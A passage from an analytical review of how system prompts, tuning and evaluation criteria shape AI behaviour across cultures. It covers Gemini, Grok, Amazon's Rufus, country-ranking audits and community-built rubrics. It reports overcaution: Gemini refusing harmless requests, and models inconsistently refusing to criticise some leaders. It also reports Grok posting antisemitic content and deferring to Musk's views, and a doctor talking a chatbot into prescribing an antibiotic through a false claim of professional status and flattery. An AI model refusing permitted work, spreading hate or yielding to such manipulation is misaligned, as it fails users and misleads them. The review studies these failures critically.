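Raghavan said that the tuning failed to account for requests where showing a range of people was clearly wrong, and that over time the model became far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests. Together, these faults explain why the same product could seem both to vary people's appearance too much and to refuse to depict some people at all.

The original aim was reasonable. "Someone walking a dog" leaves the person's appearance open, and a generator that always drew the same kind of person would be imposing its own default. But "a German soldier in 1943" gives a place and a date that largely determine the person's appearance, and the product has to infer this even though the prompt doesn't mention ethnicity. Gemini instead applied a value default where history had already settled the matter, and so made a factual error. Miao and colleagues later found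 a similar gap in language models between recognising a user's country and acting on it.

In its account, Google also doesn't define a suitable range. A set of dog walkers that reflects the population of the world or of California would look odd in Seoul. Raghavan's reason, that the users come from everywhere, supports variety across all of Gemini's pictures, but it doesn't show that each user wants the whole world represented in every answer. A user in Seoul who asks for a family at dinner may well have a Korean family in mind.

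Raghavan's post is unusually direct about what Google was trying to do, and companies seldom admit in public that a deliberate default caused an error. But it is still Google's own account of an embarrassing error, written while the story was in the news. Raghavan says that Google "tuned" the feature, which could mean further training, hidden instructions or automatic changes to the user's request, so outsiders cannot tell which of these failed. He also does not say how many historical requests went wrong, and the pictures that users shared were naturally the most startling ones.

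Google began letting some users generate images of people again in August 2024, but the episode remained a political issue. President Trump's 2025 procurement order cites an unnamed AI model that changed the race or sex of Vikings and popes.

### Grok's instructions and what followed

Grok, a chatbot developed by Elon Musk's company xAI, answers people publicly on Musk's social network, X. In 2025, its system prompt caused three scandals.

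xAI let users see the chatbot's prompt, which is how they noticed in February that it included an instruction to ignore sources that accuse Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. According to Fortune (2025), the xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee had added the instruction without asking anyone, and that the company reversed the change once people pointed it out.

In May, Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball, video games and the name of a streaming service. When the computer scientist Jen Golbeck sent it a photograph from a dog show and asked whether it was true, Grok discussed attacks on white farmers. Musk, who grew up in South Africa, has repeated the claim of genocide, which the South African government strongly denies. According to an Associated Press report in Newsday (2025), xAI said an "unauthorized modification"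 had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub.

The worst episode began over a weekend in July, when xAI told Grok not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated, and to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that by Tuesday the chatbot had called itself "MechaHitler", posted antisemitic stereotypes and recommended Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate". xAI removed the "politically incorrect" line the same day. Poland planned to report the company to the European Commission, and Turkey blocked some access to Grok.

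Most early accounts blamed that line, but xAI blamed others. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Simon Willison (2025), the company said it had run "multiple ablations", tests that remove parts of the instructions to see which ones matter, and had identified three lines. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep things engaging.

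The last two instructions could appear in almost any company's prompt. But on a thread full of hostility towards Jews, matching the tone means joining in the hostility. An instruction about the style of the replies changed their content, as did the one-answer instruction that Wang and Suresh tested.

There are good reasons to doubt that the prompt was the only cause. Willison cites the programmer Ian Bicking, who doubted that a small prompt change could push other companies' models into Nazism. If he is right, xAI's training had left Grok unusually susceptible, and the prompt only triggered the behavior. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, told NPR that models do not precisely understand their system prompts, so a developer cannot count on an instruction having only its intended effect.

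xAI corrected another fault that month, which it did not trace to any instruction. When users asked Grok 4 "What do you think?", the model reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, and then defaulted to its owner's views by searching for what Musk or xAI had said. xAI added a line telling Grok to rely on its own analysis instead of the stated beliefs of Musk, the company or earlier versions of Grok.

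### Replaying the old prompts

*The New York Times* ran the test most like the Spanish insurer's comparison of answers with and without a line of the prompt. Its reporters put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under the system prompts that xAI had used at different times. According to The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok’s answers*, the updates up to 11 July moved the answers to the right on more than half the questions. The shift was largest on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on subjects such as abortion and discrimination.

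One question was whether the political left or right had been more violent since 2016. Under the May prompt, Grok responded that it could not answer without neutral statistics. Under the prompt of 6 July, it responded that the left had been associated with more violent incidents. A version that xAI sells to businesses, which does not have these editorial instructions, gave more neutral answers to the 41 questions, similar to those of ChatGPT and Gemini.

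This is better evidence than the scandals, because the reporters could change the prompt and ask the same questions again. The method still depends on having the right prompts. xAI had blamed the July posts on a line about not being afraid to offend, but Willison noticed that this line never appeared in the prompts the company had published. xAI updated the public copy by hand at the time, and a test based only on that copy would have missed one of the instructions the company considered most important.

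The questions also measure left and right as Americans understand them. They would not show that a user in Nairobi who asked about baseball got an argument about South African farms, or that "mainstream media" means something different in a country where the government owns the television stations.

### Grok since then

The Decoder reports that on 15 July xAI restored a prompt line allowing "politically incorrect" answers, a week after removing it. Accounts since then differ on whether xAI publishes its prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* credited xAI with regularly releasing the full prompts for its Grok products. In April 2026, Willison wrote that Anthropic was the only major AI company publishing the prompts for its chat products. xAI may have stopped releasing them in between, or Willison may not have counted its releases.

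More recent tests suggest that factors other than the system prompt also shape a chatbot's answers. In *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026), scripted users revealed their politics in small talk and then asked the assistant for its view. Grok 3 tended to accommodate both liberal and conservative users on abortion, while the newer Grok 4.3 tended to accommodate only conservatives. Timoneda notes that an outside observer usually cannot tell whether training, the system prompt or a filter produced such behaviour.

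Search results also affect a chatbot's answers. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d’Elon Musk* (2026) describes a study by Convovo and Tapan Parikh of Cornell University in which Grok recommended the Republican in 92% of nearly 500 election contests, drawing partly on conservative sources. Without web access, it declined to choose in 27 of 30 cases. The researchers also found that some queries contained additional instructions the user could not see. A published system prompt therefore reveals less than it did when the prompt was the main thing a company added.

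### Instructions as causes

The three cases support different conclusions. Dey and colleagues compared Myna Bolo's answers with a set of criteria, and nothing about the chatbot changed. Anyone who knows Indian hospitals can see that the criterion on IUD costs is wrong, but it would take an experiment to find out whether such criteria lead developers to build worse products for India. A developer who trained a chatbot to score well on these criteria would have a reason to teach it about American insurance, but there is no evidence that anyone has done so.

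For Gemini, the claim that a company's choice caused what users saw rests almost entirely on Google's own account, because the image feature launched with the tuning already in place and outsiders had no earlier version to compare. The evidence for Grok is stronger because the behaviour appeared within days of prompt changes, the worst of it stopped after xAI intervened, and the answers changed again in the reporters' replay. xAI's own ablations would be the best evidence, but the company named the three lines in its statement without reporting how often Grok misbehaved with and without each.

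These cases don't show how often such problems occur in ordinary use. The Grok posts became news because they were extreme, and "more than half" refers to 41 survey questions, not to what people ask on X. The 92% does measure a frequency, but it combines the effects of training, instructions and search results. The cases do show that one line of instructions or one evaluation criterion can do serious damage, and that the people who wrote it may not see the problem until users complain.

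## Studies of users and audits of live products

Users complained about Grok because its posts were hard to miss, but most cultural defaults are much less obvious. If a writing assistant suggests "Christmas" to someone who was about to write about Diwali, the writer may reject the suggestion, accept it or barely notice it, and testing the model alone can't show which.

### Indian and American writers with the same assistant

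Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, ran an experiment with 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four short texts in English: one about a favourite food, one about a favourite public figure, one about a favourite festival or holiday, and an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. The researchers randomly assigned 36 of the Indians and 29 of the Americans to get AI suggestions as they typed. The suggestions, up to ten words long, appeared in grey, as in Gmail, and participants could press Tab to accept them.

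OpenAI's GPT-4o generated the suggestions from a prompt that included the topic but no country. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and is far behind current models, so the experiment is better evidence of how people respond to suggestions than of what today's assistants suggest.

For the Indian participants, the first food GPT-4o suggested was always pizza or sushi, and the first festival was always Christmas. No Indian participant wrote about the first celebrity it suggested. Most people kept to their own subjects. Three Indians who had suggestions wrote about sushi, while none of those without suggestions did. The share who wrote about Christmas hardly differed (5 of 36 with suggestions and 3 of 24 without). Indian public figures appeared in 44% of the Indians' essays written with suggestions and 54% of those written without. The groups were small, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

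### The productivity gap

The paper's abstract reports greater efficiency gains for Americans. The basic figures don't show that.

| | Indians | Americans |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
| Average time per task with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Share of the final text that came from suggestions | 53% | 42% |

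Indians and Americans saved a similar amount of time, and a statistical test found no clear difference. The gap appears only when the researchers divide each person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. Indians accepted more, so they score lower at the same speed. For example, a person who writes 30 words a minute scores 10 if they accept three suggestions and 6 if they accept five. The measure also doesn't account for how fast people write without help, and the unassisted Indians took longer than the unassisted Americans.

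Agarwal and colleagues think Indians had to work harder for the same benefit because the suggestions suited them less. As evidence, they report that Indians changed an accepted suggestion in 63.5% of tasks and Americans in 59.4%, a difference they call highly significant. But to test it, they resampled the same data 100 times for each group and treated each resample as new evidence. The resampled percentages had a standard deviation of more than four points, so a gap of about four points could easily be chance.

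### How Indian writing moved

The evidence that the two groups' writing converged is stronger. The researchers used an OpenAI model to turn each text into a list of 3,072 numbers that represents its meaning, then compared pairs of texts on the same topic:

similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the two lists, and a result of 1 means they point in the same direction. The average similarity between an Indian text and an American one was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them. Texts by people from the same country also became more alike.

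To find out which group's writing had changed, the researchers compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Suggestions brought Indian writing closer to unassisted American writing by 0.22 standard deviations, and American writing closer to unassisted Indian writing by 0.12. Both effects are small. The simplest explanation is that both groups moved towards GPT-4o's style, which was closer to how the Americans already wrote.

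Indian participants accepted more suggested text, which may explain part of the asymmetry. Agarwal and colleagues decline to adjust for this, arguing that heavier reliance on AI is itself a cultural difference with real effects. That is fair for measuring how AI changes Indian writing, but it makes the result weaker evidence that the suggestions themselves favor American writing. The significance tests also overstate the certainty because they treat thousands of pairs as independent when the same few dozen people wrote all the texts.

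The team also trained a simple program to guess each writer's country. Its accuracy fell from 90.6% on unassisted texts to 83.5% on assisted ones. On the emails alone, where the task did not ask about food or festivals, it fell from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Corrected grammar doesn't seem to explain the change, since suggestions reduced errors by a similar amount in both groups. Stock phrases may explain some of it. "Finds you well" was among the most common suggestions for the email and is not obviously more American than Indian.

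The essays about Diwali show the kind of cultural detail that could be lost. One unassisted writer described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi and celebrating for four days, while an assisted writer mentioned lights and sweets and accepted a suggestion that it was a time of "happiness and warmth". The contrast is only an illustration, because these were different people and the researchers chose the examples. Participants earned $2 for four texts with a minimum length, which gave them a reason to accept filler. Someone writing to a real boss would probably take more care.

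### What users want to know about system prompts

The Indian writers could reject each suggestion, but like users of most products, they could not see the instructions behind it. Neumann and colleagues surveyed 109 people in 19 countries about such instructions. All spoke English and had used a chatbot. More than half lived in Britain or the United States, while three lived in India and three in Kenya.

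The survey explained what a system prompt is, showed extracts from real ones and asked participants what worried them. It then presented mock-ups of ways a chat app could disclose its prompt. Of the participants, 68% said they wanted some insight into system prompts, 21% said it depended and 11% said they did not. The paper's headline figure of 89% combines the first two groups. Those who said it depended often mentioned legal, medical or financial advice, or a refusal they could not understand.

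People mainly wanted information about the prompt to judge whether to trust the system and to learn what it could and could not do. About 60% of those who answered the question on timing wanted it when they first used a product, and 55% wanted it after an update. People were divided between wanting the whole prompt and wanting a summary.

Most participants (79%) wanted some influence over the prompt, but only 8% wanted to edit it freely. More wanted to set preferences (20%) or choose from ready-made options (15%). One participant was unsure how their own changes would affect the answers.

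Participants divided 100 points among ten possible risks, and biased worldviews received the most, with an average of 16.4. One participant worried about advice that was "incorrect or illegal based on the place it is asked", which can happen when the country is left unstated.

These are stated preferences, and it is easy to say yes to more information, especially just after a survey has explained the risks of not having it. Research on defaults gives some reason to expect that fewer people would open a settings page than say they want one. Disclosure also helps only if the assumption is written in the disclosed text, and a prompt might not mention any country.

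### Amazon's Rufus and the missing "is"

Outsiders can still test a product by asking it questions. Rufus is a shopping chatbot that Amazon has offered to its US customers since September 2024. Harvey, Kizilcec and Koenecke (2025) tested it by hand in Amazon's mobile app for *A Framework for Auditing Chatbots for Dialect-Based Quality-of-Service Harms*. They used example questions that Amazon had published, such as "Is this jacket machine washable?"

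The researchers used a program that applies grammatical rules recorded by linguists to rewrite the questions in African American, Appalachian, Chicano, Indian and Singaporean English. They kept the standard American versions for comparison. They then removed the capital letters, removed the punctuation and added typing errors, one step at a time, producing 720 prompts.

Rufus gave significantly more wrong answers to questions in African American, Indian and Singaporean English than to the standard versions. It was also more likely to ask for clarification or say that it lacked information when the question was in Indian or Singaporean English.

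A large share of the errors came from questions that left out the verb "to be", as African American and Singaporean English often do ("This jacket machine washable?"). When a question about a specific product lacked the verb, Rufus failed to answer 25 times out of 36 (69%) and searched for other products instead. When otherwise identical questions included the verb, Rufus was wrong 6 times out of 108 (6%).

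This probably happens because "this jacket machine washable" looks like a search query. If so, anyone who dropped the verb would get the same result, and the fault lies in how Rufus interprets short messages. The outcome is still unfair, because people whose dialect drops the verb are the most likely to be affected. As with the tomato harvester, nobody needs to have intended this. It should also be easy to fix, because the developers know what to train for.

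A program wrote the dialect versions of the questions, not customers. Harvey and colleagues caution that the audit shows bias against text in a dialect, which is not the same as bias against its speakers. Speakers may use more standard English with a shop's chatbot, and they use vocabulary that the program doesn't add. Native speakers had checked the program's output in every dialect except Singaporean English. This was also the only dialect that still produced significantly more wrong answers than standard English when both versions contained typing errors.

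The researchers also built an inexpensive imitation of Rufus from GPT-4o mini and a system prompt that someone had posted online as Rufus's own. The imitation matched the real product more than 90% of the time in whether it expressed uncertainty. Imitations like this let outsiders test far more prompts, but this one had no access to Amazon's product pages, so testing it could not have revealed the failure with the jacket.

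### Twenty million forced choices

The largest of these audits, *The silicon gaze*, used a setup further from what users see. Kerche, Zook and Graham sent GPT-4o mini 20.3 million questions between March and May 2025, each asking it to compare two places, as in "Which country is safer, Germany or Brazil?" The 311 comparisons ranged from business climate and bread to which people are smarter or smellier. The places included 197 countries and territories, and also states, cities and neighbourhoods. A developer instruction required the model to reply with one name and included the sentence "You have to pick one."

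The researchers asked about every pair of countries twice, reversing the order the second time, so each ranking took 197 × 196 = 38,612 questions. A country gained a point for each rival it beat both times and lost a point for each rival that beat it both times. If the two answers conflicted, neither country's score changed.

The University of Oxford's *New study finds ChatGPT amplifies global inequalities* (2026) describes the research as an analysis of more than 20 million ChatGPT queries. The researchers wrote all of these queries and sent them directly to the model, bypassing the ChatGPT app, though readers could take the description to mean questions that users had asked. France ranked first for both "better bread" and "more artsy" people. For where people are "smarter", every high-income country was in the top group, most African countries were in the lowest, and Chad came last.

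The app behaves differently. When the researchers asked it to name the best country in the world, it gave a long reply with several criteria and no single winner. The countries it listed were still all rich and mostly Western, so the same preference may remain in a milder form, but this was only one reply.

Forcing a model to choose can also create a preference that would not otherwise appear, as Khan and colleagues found with GPT-4o and nationalities. The scores don't measure how strong a preference is. A model that favours France very slightly every time gives it as many points as a model with a strong bias. The choices were also not fully consistent, as the model might pick A over B and B over C, but then C over A.

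About 16% of the comparisons between countries ended in ties or refusals, most often when the question was insulting, such as which people are uglier. Kerche and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback taught the model to avoid insulting individuals but not to avoid judging whole societies. They attribute many of the low rankings to a shortage of accessible text, particularly in English, about places such as sub-Saharan Africa. That would explain why the model overlooks local breads such as *kisra*, but a large amount of unflattering text could also produce low rankings. Some comparisons have a factual basis, since some countries are safer than others, but comparisons of who is smarter do not.

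Few people ask a chatbot which of two nations smells worse, so the results matter more for products that make the model choose, such as a travel app that recommends a single destination.

### Criticising a king or a president

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's decisions about content on its platforms, reports a test of ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI in *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026). Researchers asked the models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. According to Suzor, in *An Export We Don't Want*, the places with restrictive speech laws were Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey, and the permissive ones were Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States.

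On average, the models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones. *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026), an Associated Press story published by PBS, reports, for example, that Claude would write a pamphlet criticising Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not one criticising the king of Thailand, the Saudi crown prince or China's leader. Some models' responses cited a general policy against criticising named leaders, but the same models then criticised Trump or Charles without mentioning it.

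The Oversight Board says it cannot determine the cause. It lists as possibilities biased training data, the later training that shapes a model's behaviour, deliberate restrictions and combinations of these. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Chatbots at Risk of Spreading Government Restrictions on Speech* (2026) emphasises non-English training text that governments have influenced. Suzor, a Board member who helped lead the research, goes further and says the clear implication is that models are "somehow reflecting" repressive countries' restrictions, though "somehow" leaves the mechanism unspecified.

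The models may also have inferred the user's location from the request. The researchers sent their requests from Australia, but a request for a flyer to use in protests against the Thai king reads as if it came from Thailand, where the flyer's author could be imprisoned. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy when it refused such a request. The Board rightly warns that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is unreliable. But in a separate set of questions, models that advised against protesting often mentioned legal risk and safety, and seldom praised the government concerned.

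An auditor could test this by adding to the prompt that the protest will take place outside the Thai embassy in Canberra. If the refusals stopped, they were probably meant to protect a user presumed to be in Thailand. That default would still be bad for an Australian, and arguably patronising to a Thai dissident who knows the risks better than a chatbot. If the refusals continued, Suzor's interpretation would look much stronger.

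The comparison has other weaknesses. With only five places in each group, one or two could account for much of the difference. The groups also differ in ways besides their laws, and the models have probably seen far more English-language satire of Trump than of Cambodia's leaders. The researchers used the models through Google's and Microsoft's commercial interfaces, so the consumer apps might behave differently. At least one model, Claude Opus 4, was more than a year old when the results came out. Meta funds the Board, and one of its Llama models was tested, but Engadget's *The Oversight Board says leading AI models might be restricting free expression* reports that the company had no role in the research.

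Even for the restrictive places, the models complied with about two-thirds of the requests. A user who is refused can try another model, if they realise the refusal is specific to the one they are using.

### After the first session

Only two of these five studies involved users, 227 people in all, and neither followed them beyond one session. None measured harm, such as money lost or a benefit that someone failed to claim. The Rufus audit came closest to the real product. However, a customer who gets a wrong answer about a jacket can rephrase the question, and none of the studies measured how many customers do this.

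Agarwal and colleagues have two larger worries about years of use. Accepted suggestions could end up in the training text of future models and make those models even more Western, and people may come to see their own culture from a foreign point of view. An experiment with four short texts can't test either idea. Over time, Indian users might accept fewer suggestions as the novelty wears off, or stop noticing the suggestions altogether. An assistant might also learn each person's style from earlier emails.

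Companies could study this more easily than outsiders because they have the users and the records. The Spanish insurer could give half its customers a chatbot that states which country it assumes and the other half one that asks, then compare how many claims fail because of wrong advice. But serious mistakes are rare, so the study would have to be large. If 1% of claims failed under one design and 0.5% under the other, the insurer would need about 4,700 claims in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

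## Communities writing the grading criteria

Health advice can't be graded until someone has decided what good advice is. Physicians decided this for HealthBench, and some of their criteria did not suit women in Mumbai. Other research teams have asked affected communities to help define a good answer or a good picture. Typically, community members describe what they need, researchers turn the descriptions into questions and criteria, and people or AI judges then grade what the models produce. Much of what the community members said can get lost in this process.

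### From interviews to marks in Samiksha

*Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (Hamna, Bhat and colleagues, 2026) describes Samiksha, a benchmark of Indian health questions. Three organisations built it between June and August 2025: Microsoft Research India; the Collective Intelligence Project, which promotes public involvement in AI governance; and Karya, which offers paid data work to people with few other opportunities.

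The researchers began by interviewing five Indian health organisations, four of which already ran chatbots. They had hoped to collect sample questions with ideal answers, but the organisations had little time to write them, and open conversation proved more useful. The researchers drew eight themes from their notes, such as maternal health and care for older relatives, and added a catch-all category. The organisations received no payment.

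Karya then recruited 15 people, five native speakers each of Hindi, Kannada and Malayalam, to write questions they would ask a doctor, nurse or pharmacist. Each wrote about 50 questions at 10 rupees apiece, earning roughly 500 rupees, or $6. One asked whether wearing jeans at night makes women less likely to have children. Another asked what to do when older women at home say a newborn should be breastfed immediately but the hospital's doctors prevent it. The examples in the instructions influenced some writers. For example, a sample question about snakebite led to several about rat bites.

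The final set had 810 questions. Three models answered them: Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and Sarvam-M from the Indian company Sarvam AI. A group of 23 native speakers, including 12 of the question writers, graded the answers at 20 rupees a task. They chose "yes", "somewhat" or "no" on each of four criteria:

- clarity and fluency
- helpfulness and relevance
- accuracy, as far as a layperson could tell
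- completeness and conciseness

In a separate task, they picked the better of two answers, with no guidance on what "better" meant. They also recorded spoken explanations of their choices.

Samiksha's local knowledge is far more in its questions and graders than in its rubric, whose four criteria could have come from almost anywhere. The organisations had asked for something more specific. They wanted a chatbot to start by asking for details that users often leave out, reassure people without prescribing, avoid diagnosing too early, and take the user's family into account. The researchers condensed these requests into criteria that laypeople could apply to a single reply. As a result, a model gets no explicit credit for asking about a missing fact, and an answer that treats a woman's second pregnancy as her decision alone could get a "yes" on all four criteria.

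The graders also found accuracy hard to judge, which matters for topics like dengue and diabetes. Hamna and colleagues want experts to use a separate rubric for accuracy and safety.

### Why the AI judges' scores bunched together

Human graders ranked Qwen3 first overall and Llama last. The researchers also used GPT-4o and Sarvam-M as AI judges. Both ranked Llama last, but GPT-4o ranked Sarvam-M's answers above Qwen3's. Sarvam-M ranked Qwen3's answers above its own, so it showed no sign of self-preference.

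The AI judges gave nearly every answer close to full marks, while people's scores varied much more. Hamna and colleagues measured this with the coefficient of variation:

coefficient of variation = standard deviation / mean

It was about 0.27 for people and 0.07 for the AI judges, a ratio of 4.15. Another comparison in the same paper gives 0.29 and 0.04, a ratio of 7.3. The two AI judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with each other but only about 0.13 with people's scores.

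A low correlation is partly to be expected when a judge gives almost everything top marks, because its scores vary so little. The spread in people's scores may also reflect disagreement and carelessness, not just finer judgment. But a company that relied on these AI judges would have thought all three models excellent, and with GPT-4o as the judge it would have picked a different winner.

Hamna and colleagues suggest having AI judges do most of the ranking while people check the important cases. They say that having people grade tens of thousands of answers would cost too much. At 20 rupees each, 50,000 grades would cost a million rupees, or about $11,000, before training and supervision. That is a lot for a charity but very little for a company that trains language models.

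### Turning a statement into a yes-or-no question

*Evaluating AI-Generated Images of Cultural Artifacts with Community-Informed Rubrics* (Johnson, Sudharsan and colleagues, 2026) gives the best account of how a participant's remark becomes a grading criterion. The study uses a two-step process from the social sciences, in which people first agree on what a vague idea such as "culturally appropriate" means, and only then does someone build a tool to measure it. Participants can join the first step without knowing anything about AI.

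The team held online workshops with 10 blind or partially sighted people in Britain, 9 people from Tamil Nadu and 8 from Kerala. Each group discussed two objects, including, in the British workshops, the guide cane, which users hold diagonally across the body to detect obstacles. Facilitators presented AI-generated pictures and real photographs, with written descriptions for blind participants, and asked whether each picture could represent the object to the general public, and why. Participants then listed the features that mattered most.

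The researchers separated the visible features that participants mentioned from their reasons for mentioning them. They kept the five to ten features that participants agreed were essential, worded each so that the answer was yes or no, and grouped them by reason. The guide-cane rubric has seven criteria:

| Reason | Criteria |
|---|---|
| A blind person must be able to use it | The cane is not deformed |
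| | The handle is not curved |
| | It is a long stick, about five feet |
| | Its body has white sections |
| | It has a tip at the bottom |
| Nobody should confuse it with something that mainly sighted people use | It is not a wooden walking stick |
| | It has no decorative stripes, like a candy cane |

A picture passes only if it meets all seven criteria, so small errors by the judge add up. If a judge got each criterion right 95% of the time, independently of the others, it would pass only about 70% (0.95⁷) of the pictures that should pass.

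Participants disagreed about whether red reflective tape on the cane was acceptable, so the researchers left it out of the rubric. In Britain, red bands on a white cane mean that its user is both deaf and blind. The rubric allows canes with or without tape, but a careless judge could mistake the bands for candy-cane stripes and reject the picture. Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that dropping disputed criteria may reproduce the dominant view.

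When a researcher applied the finished rubrics to the workshop pictures, the results matched the majority's verdict more than 80% of the time. This is a weak test because the same verdicts had shaped the rubrics. Participants had also disagreed with one another on a third of the pictures.

### What the machine-written rubrics got wrong

The team also had GPT-4o write a rubric for each object. Some were respectable, such as the one for the Kasavu sari, a white garment from Kerala, which included the golden border and overlapped substantially with the community's version. However, the rubric for the braille notetaker, a device for writing and reading notes by touch, required "a display for visual feedback", which is no use to a blind person. The rubric for the mridangam, a South Indian drum, omitted the black circle on the drumhead that gives the instrument its tone.

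Participants' preferences are a more lasting argument for workshops than these mistakes, which a newer model might avoid. Notetakers may have either a braille keyboard or an ordinary one, but blind participants wanted pictures to show a braille keyboard because it emphasises a culture of touch. Even complete information about these devices would not give a model a basis for making that choice on participants' behalf.

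GPT-4o also applied the community's rubrics to 300 new pictures, 50 of each object, and agreed with a researcher's verdict 78% to 88% of the time, depending on the object. But most of the pictures were bad, and for five of the six objects, rejecting every picture would have produced at least as much agreement. The researchers accepted only 10% of the mridangam pictures, for example, so rejecting them all would have given 90% agreement, compared with GPT-4o's 84%. GPT-4o was clearly useful only for guide canes, where its agreement was 84% and rejecting every picture would have given 60%. It correctly judged whether a cane was white 98% of the time, but whether braille dots were in a valid arrangement only 39% of the time.

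### Judgments that do not fit a checklist

Qadri, Díaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Case for "Thick Evaluations" of Cultural Representation in AI*, doubt that a checklist can capture most of what people notice. They take the term from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle: a thin description of a wink records the movement of the eyelid, and a thick one explains what it means. The four researchers, all at Google, worked with 37 people in India, Pakistan and Sri Lanka. Participants wrote prompts based on their own lives, commented on the resulting pictures alone, and then discussed them in workshops of about four hours. They found five kinds of fault:

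| Fault | Example |
|---|---|
| Incorrectness | Sri Lanka's Lotus Tower does not look like the real one |
| Missingness | Pictures of Sri Lanka, an island, never include a beach |
| Lack of specificity | Clothes in a picture of Pakistan look more Arab |
| Incoherence | People go boating at a gurdwara, a Sikh place of worship |
| Connotation | Every Pakistani man has a beard |

A judge with a photograph of the Lotus Tower could check the first of these. The last is much harder to check, because one picture of a bearded Pakistani man is accurate, and the stereotype appears only across many pictures. A rubric that grades pictures one at a time, as the guide-cane rubric does, can't be used to detect it.

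Participants also struggled to explain some of their objections, saying things like "there's a vibe". If nobody can state the fact behind an objection, a rubric author cannot include that fact in a criterion.

Discussion sometimes prevented mistakes that one person would have made alone. One participant described egg-breaking contests held for the festival of Nauroz in Skardu, in northern Pakistan. Another had never heard of people celebrating Nauroz in Lahore or Karachi. Someone from Lahore who was grading alone might have assumed an AI had made up the egg contest.

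### Five African communities and five AI judges

In *Toward Cultural Alignment* (Ochieng, Ali and colleagues, 2026), 19 people judged 199 illustrated stories about everyday life with diabetes. The participants were Hausa from Nigeria, Kikuyu and Luo from Kenya, AmaXhosa from South Africa and Xichangana speakers from Mozambique. They marked the words and parts of pictures that felt right or wrong, scored each story from 0 to 100, and discussed their scores in 15 focus groups.

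The researchers sorted the complaints into eight types. In some stories, the model used another community's customs. Sadza, a Zimbabwean food, appeared in stories about Kikuyu, Luo and AmaXhosa characters. In others, the model made things up, such as by describing a Xhosa dance as a dish. One Mozambican participant objected to a character wearing a hat to a hospital appointment, which is disrespectful in Mozambique, and another found the Portuguese too Brazilian. The remaining types were local names dropped into generic stories, pictures that contradicted the text, stereotypes, and omission.

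It is hard to write a rubric that accounts for what a story leaves out. One AmaXhosa participant described a story as one that "anybody from any culture could narrate", although it contained no particular mistake. A rubric that only penalises errors would give that story full marks. If the rubric also awards points for mentioning a local name or food, the model can earn them by adding one to the same generic story, but participants disliked that too.

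Five AI judges, including GPT-5.5, scored the same stories. For the Luo stories, their scores correlated closely with people's, at 0.82 to 0.89. For the AmaXhosa stories, no judge's correlation was statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. The AmaXhosa raters agreed with one another about as well as the Luo raters did, so disagreement among human raters doesn't explain the difference. For the Mozambican stories, people gave an average of 24.5 out of 100, while the judges scored 35 to 45 points higher. A company that checked its judge only on Luo stories would have missed these problems.

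### Health chatbots in Latin America

For *Towards culturally-appropriate conversational AI for health in the majority world*, Peters, Espinoza and colleagues (2025) started earlier in the process, by asking what happens when people seek medical help. In 2024 they held eight workshops with 108 people in Peru, Argentina and Latin American communities in London and Cardiff. Participants made up stories about health conversations from simple drawings, so they could use their own experience without revealing it. They then tried a chatbot built on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which was already dated at the time.

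Many of the stories involved things that a chatbot's designer might not think of as culture. A participant in Lima said that clinics often turn away older people who arrive without their adult children. Others described unaffordable medicine, criminals who posed as health workers, and in-laws who saw no need for a hospital birth. HealthBench gives points for telling users when to seek care, but advice to see a doctor may be incomplete for an older person in Lima unless it includes bringing a relative.

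Participants also said what a chatbot should not do, such as diagnose, prescribe or misuse patients' data. One doctor in Córdoba got the workshop chatbot to recommend an antibiotic by claiming professional status, then got a dose by flattering it. This exchange would make a good test case, but Peters and colleagues produced themes and a general framework, so a developer would still have to write the test questions and grading criteria.

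### Who settled the criteria

| Study | Who supplied the questions or prompts | Who judged the results | Who settled the criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indian health questions | Paid workers, on themes from five organisations | Paid workers and AI judges | Researchers, using the organisations' advice |
| Pictures of artefacts | Researchers | Workshop participants, researchers and an AI judge | Researchers, using participants' statements |
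| South Asian pictures | Participants | Participants | Nobody; researchers described five kinds of fault |
| African stories | Researchers | Community members and AI judges | Researchers |
| Latin American health chatbot | Participants' stories, adapted by researchers | Participants, informally | Nobody; researchers grouped comments into themes |

Community members did not have the final say over the criteria in any of these studies. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020) raise concerns about this kind of arrangement in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*. They distinguish between participation as work, where people's labour improves a system; participation as consultation, where designers ask for views during a short project; and participation as justice, where both sides build a lasting partnership that benefits them. They warn against "participation-washing", in which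 an organisation presents one of the weaker forms as if it shared power. Johnson and colleagues openly describe their one-off workshops as consultation.

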